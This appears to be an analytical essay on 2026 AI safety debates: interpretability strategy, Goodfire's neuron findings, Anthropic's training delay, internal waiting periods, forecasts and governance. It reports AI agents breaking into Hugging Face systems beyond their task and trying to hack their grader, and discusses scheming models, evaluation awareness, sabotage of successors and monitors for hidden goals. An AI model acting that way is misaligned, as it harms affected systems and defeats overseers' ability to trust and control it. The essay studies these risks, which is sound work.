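Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied to Google DeepMind within days. Writing in a personal capacity, Gao (2025) argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that deep understanding is most valuable when a model's behaviour fits several explanations, as it would if the model were scheming. He compared partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a debugger shows the programmer at once how many assumptions were wrong.

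Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models. A developer who doesn't know why a safety method works can't predict which new designs it will fail on, just as someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works can't predict when it will break again.

Gao also denies that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace part of a model with their explanation of it and check whether the model performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker tests and gradually make them harder. Gao sees this as room for progress, though it also shows that the goal is far away.

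Some of the progress is substantial. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team does this by training new models designed to be readable, and Gao hopes to build a readable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model. Gao admits that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible.

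A commenter on Gao's essay argued that to be certain of even one answer about a model, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network could overturn it, and that a large model contains far too much detail for that. The commenter still wanted some researchers to pursue the ambitious programme, because its results seemed more likely to apply to very different systems.

In the comments on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the reasoning behind Google DeepMind's change. He argued that asking how research will pay off within ten years steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected curiosity may produce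 the biggest breakthroughs. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to support, but they expect researchers to choose it too often because it is enjoyable.

### Goodfire's claim about individual neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that a misunderstanding had been one of the main obstacles to the ambitious programme. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

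Cammarata thinks that a neuron that seemed to respond to a random mixture of inputs has usually expanded from one pattern to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how strictly someone defines a single job and how many weak activations they count.

Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, found related evidence. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's calculations at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same researchers, tests neurons on practical safety tasks. Neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful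 text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), adds that neurons are sparse, meaning that a model needs only a small share of them at any moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) objected that the supporting figures came from a single model, and tested 23 other models or variants of various sizes. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest, so an explanation of what it was doing would have far more parts.

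If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network directly instead of first untangling it, which makes the ambitious programme more promising than it seemed in 2025. But a complete account still isn't possible. In a network with a million neurons, the 2–4% that nobody understands would be 20,000 to 40,000 neurons, which could be enough to contain the hidden plan that researchers want to rule out. Researchers would also have to understand how the readable neurons work together.

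### Who would pay for the slow work

The Google DeepMind team argued that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on practical problems than on complete reverse-engineering. It did not ask everyone to stop working on reverse-engineering, which it called one bet among several, and it said it was hard to tell whether too many people were doing that work.

Where the next researcher would be most useful depends on what the others are working on. Now that Anthropic's team has also moved toward practical work, the argument for adding another person to it is weaker than it was in 2025, even if it was right then. Each team could reasonably leave slow research to the other, and too little of it might get done.

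The field isn't close to that yet. It has grown from a handful of people to hundreds in about five years, according to the podcaster Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview. Gao's group works on ambitious methods at OpenAI, and Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* commits that company to building frontier systems that people can understand. But the two companies may not stay independent of each other. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and Sam Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. A deal could give the research much more computing power, but it could also make the research depend on the same kind of quarterly budget that left the Superalignment team short.

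### Near-term work for a long-term reason

An interpretability tool that takes a year to build may be meant to address harm from a model that is ten years away. Google DeepMind's team distinguishes its approach from applied interpretability, which treats a present use, such as catching today's misuse, as the objective. The team wanted to suppress evaluation awareness in highly capable future models, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best substitutes available. Treating present problems as practice for later ones is an old idea, and here the team also measures the results.

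Anthropic's reasons are more mixed. Its team has incidents to explain now, and would have good reason to do this work even if models stopped improving. But Lindsey also wants to predict how training will affect the alignment of later models, and worries about how much of their thinking will be invisible from outside. Gao also worries about scheming in future systems, so the disagreement is largely about which research will help with those systems.

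The companies could test whether their near-term work has the long-term value they expect. They could develop a monitor on one model, train some copies of the next few generations to have a known hidden goal, and see whether the monitor finds it without adjustments. If it keeps finding the goal, the practical work is producing lasting knowledge. If researchers have to rebuild the monitor for every generation, it may still be worth having, but Gao's case for slower research becomes much stronger.

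## Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

Safety research that takes a long time is more useful if dangerous models arrive later, and a company can delay them somewhat by holding back its own next model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic had gone public 11 days before the announcement.

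### Why Amodei now wants to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published that September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI progress. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. A model writes code and runs experiments, so researchers finish the next model sooner, and that model then speeds up work on the one after it.

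METR found evidence of this at Anthropic after the company let it study internal data and interview staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup.

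Amodei's other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face. A group of AI agents from OpenAI had attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

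Losing control of AI agents is by nature a long-term risk, but Amodei dated this version of it to between March and September 2027, well within the medium term. His forecast is more specific than his 2023 warning about biological weapons, though he again gave no probability.

When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could say what developers should do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

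This is a good argument about alignment experiments, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar one for studying current models. It is less convincing about the other purposes a pause could have served. Amodei also wants more time for the public to debate how society should use AI. That debate didn't require capable models to experiment on, so people could have used a pause in 2023 for it.

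### What Anthropic did

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a US law on frontier AI and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily. The main measures address different dangers:

| Measure | Main danger |
|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks | Theft of the model, or poor alignment |
| Move more than 100 technical staff to safety and security | Weak internal security and monitoring |
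| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Self-improvement that people can't follow or control |
| Pause general release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Misuse by customers, such as cyberattacks |

Anthropic delayed the training, not just the release, because a thief can copy a model as soon as it exists. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so better security in February would not undo a theft in January. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work wasn't good enough by January.

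According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't measure how much safer the company became, since one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones.

The pause on releases protects the public from misuse but doesn't necessarily slow research, because Anthropic can still use an unreleased model itself. The 14-day wait is therefore important, because it applies inside the company. None of the measures mainly addresses present harm to users, such as a chatbot's effect on distressed teenagers, although better alignment might help with that too.

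### Fourteen days, or 60 to 90

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait than Anthropic has adopted, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes his explanation that self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data, which is fairly harmless. At the other extreme, models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to do this and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to allow it. He hopes a waiting period can keep companies somewhere between these extremes.

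A delay gives testers time to find a problem in a model before the model can pass it on. For example, a model that sabotages its work could damage its successor's training within days if researchers start using the model immediately.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a similar legal rule could work:

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model and sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of it, which proves exactly which version the developer will test.
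2. For a fixed number of days, staff may use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.
3. The developer may keep training the model in the meantime. If the rule stopped training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.
4. The rule covers any version substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a developer can't avoid it by improving a model in many small steps.

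Anthropic's version of the delay covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and bans its use only in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety researchers can therefore use a new model immediately. This is sensible, but the company will have to decide how to treat work that is both safety and capabilities research, such as getting a model to follow instructions more faithfully.

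Fourteen days may also be too short to reveal the failures that worry Amodei most. annawang points out that short tests are less likely to reveal problems involving groups of agents, long tasks or memory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were acting as a group.

The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 days to investor pressure and the need to keep up with competitors. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment that Anthropic may lengthen. In his view, even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

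### How much time the measures gain

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, put both measures into its computer model of how AI could speed up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The waiting period does more. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

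| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The training delay has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the current model lets the company do research twice as fast as people could alone, and the next model would make it 2.1 times as fast. During a six-week delay, the company would do 84 days' worth of unaided research instead of about 88. With the new model, it could make up the difference in two days.

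The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. It also matters more as progress gets faster. If the speed at which AI does research doubles once a year, a model that is 14 days old is about 3% slower than the newest one. If the speed doubles every 30 days, the older model is about 28% slower. Each delay also puts off the next improvement, so the total delay can be longer than the wait.

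These estimates rest on generous assumptions. For the 60-to-90-day wait, Lifland assumed the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. The 14-day figures depend on Anthropic keeping its rule throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, though so far it has promised only an experiment. The results are all medians from wide ranges, and nobody can yet check them against a real case. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay.

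Even so, the figures are a problem for Amodei's own argument. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would gain about four months. Research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. The training delay is easier to defend because its main purpose was to improve security and alignment before the next model existed, which the two-to-three-day figure doesn't measure.

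### Competitors, China and lost benefits

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead. This is compatible with the estimate of two to three days because the two figures measure different things. A product can reach customers six weeks late, and lose sales as a result, while the company's research falls only a few days behind. If that happened here, the delay hurt Anthropic's business more than it slowed progress toward dangerous AI.

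On LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) explained why Anthropic might refuse to stop alone. The commenter argued that leaving the race is a bad bet if fast development has about an 80% chance of going well in Anthropic's hands and a 60% chance in a competitor's.

The result depends on how Anthropic affects other companies. If it stays in the race and has a one in three chance of reaching the most powerful systems first, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67%, compared with 60% if it leaves. But if its presence makes every company hurry, lowering that chance by seven percentage points whichever company wins, staying is slightly worse than leaving. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company accelerates the field, but he thinks a careful leader's good influence outweighs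 this. Both effects are hard to measure.

Companies could avoid much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down by doing it together, because a 60-day wait that applies to all of them leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged. But Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, which is one reason he wants legislation.

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched some of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities within about five months. Better security helps because it makes the latest American models harder to steal. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls on AI technology while it seeks an agreement with China on safety.

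Delay has a downside even if no competitor catches up. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If slowing AI by a year led to 10 million deaths that new treatments would have prevented, the delay would have to lower the probability of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points to save lives on average, since about eight billion people are alive. This calculation leaves out future generations, so it avoids the objection that their number outweighs every present concern. But it requires an estimate of how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, and a six-week delay would reduce it by much less.

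### Who can put safety before profit

Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market listing on record. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider more than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before the listing, the company must balance three things:

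- its shareholders' financial interests
- the interests of people materially affected by what it does
- the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit

This duty allows directors to accept a loss for the sake of safety but doesn't require them to put safety first. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of the duty.

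Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The filing warns that public shareholders generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the extra votes were meant to help protect the founders from outside pressure.

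The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a separate power. It can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Four of its five seats are filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

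The trust can replace directors who neglect safety, but it can't directly stop a training run or a release. According to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, found that Anthropic's filing to go public doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the company can change the policy with its board's approval. OpenAI's arrangement is clearer on paper because the safety committee of its non-profit foundation can halt a release even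 if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Paul Christiano, who had worked on human feedback, joined the foundation's board in September 2026.

Shareholders can still pressure Anthropic without winning a vote, because the company needs their money. Mowshowitz calculated from the filing that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Even with everything it raised in the listing, it will need rapidly growing revenue or more investment to meet those commitments, and a long delay would threaten both.

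The founders' wealth also depends on the share price. According to Lichtenberg, each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, though all have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. On the day Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose $14.57, which made each founder's holding worth about $3.5 billion more.

That rise of 15.9% suggests that investors weren't alarmed by a six-week delay, though other news may have affected the price. It shows little about how they would react to a year-long delay. The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, so a founder worried about money had some reason for caution. The founders had the votes to ignore investors, and Amodei was willing to announce a delay, but the public can't be sure that he or his successors would do the same if the cost were much higher.

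The filing also describes a business that depends on the process Amodei wants to limit. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors it will lose to competitors without it. Amodei could reply that he objects only to self-improvement without human control, and that models could still help with research during a waiting period. But a company that expects to lose unless it automates its research has a strong reason to interpret "human control" loosely.

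### Critics who want a full pause

Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but rejects this position. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. It favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan answers Amodei's concern about authoritarian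 states, but only if American companies can restart quickly enough and the government can tell whether China is also slowing down.

The project also disagrees with Amodei about how a law should slow companies. He wants the government to be able to block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a popular plan of this kind, in which a company must convince outside auditors that its model is safe before deploying it. Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under pressure to continue, auditors might approve the model anyway. The plan also doesn't address the theft of research secrets before deployment. The project would rather limit the computing power companies may use for AI research, which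 an inspector could check without deciding whether a model is safe.

Amodei's broader defence of building frontier models is the "race to the top", in which a careful company leads others to copy its safety practices. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of these practices, for example, he asks the candidate to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice.

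Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He objects more strongly that Anthropic encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains are worth the added racing. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can have some of this influence without being in the lead.

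Häggström is harsher, comparing AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 85. He assumes there will be six more generations of models before people lose control, so a 14-day wait before each would gain at most 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate for the same wait is less than half that. Häggström argues that a company which might destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do. As the commenter's calculation shows, this argument omits the risk that stopping alone could leave the work to less careful companies. But the calculation also shows that the case for continuing depends on Anthropic not speeding up the race much.

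### Critics who see self-interest

Other critics suspect that AI companies benefit from calls to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics accused the signatories of virtue signalling and naivety about China. The critics also suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and asked why the industry needed the government's help to stop work it could stop itself.

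Anthropic's delay partly answers the last question, since the company acted before any law required it to. The suspicion of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. A company with more than $100 billion can afford auditors and a 90-day wait more easily than a new competitor can. But Amodei's proposals would also restrict Anthropic, and the waiting period would apply only to models significantly more capable than existing ones. He also wants US states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company that only wanted to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either.

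One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would then have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose a fake delay.

Records of how Anthropic used its chips would be better evidence of what it gave up by delaying. If it had scheduled a large pretraining run for November and then used much of that capacity for alignment experiments, the delay was a real sacrifice. If it had always planned to use the chips in those weeks to refine existing models or serve customers, it gave up very little. Outsiders can't see these records, but evaluators working inside the company might.

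### Embedded evaluators and the other companies

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company follows its safety rules, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Without this kind of access, nobody outside a company could confirm that it was keeping a promise to wait 14 days.

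Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR employees had received this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR's finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed supported Amodei's argument for slowing down, so it did little to test METR's independence. A better test would be a report that Anthropic had broken its own waiting period.

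OpenAI took a similar step in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's position is awkward because OpenAI has discussed buying it. METR's presence inside both companies may make them easier to compare, if its agreements allow it to publish the same kinds of information about each.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants to control the pace of frontier AI development. It had already paused some of its training in August, but only after the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's decision is more unusual because, by Amodei's account, no incident forced it.

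Google DeepMind's published safety rules use capability thresholds rather than a fixed wait, which avoids delaying harmless models but works only if the company's tests detect the dangerous ones. Google competes with Anthropic but also profits if it does well. Lichtenberg lists Google among the business partners that hold Anthropic shares without ordinary votes, so it has almost no say in how long Anthropic waits.
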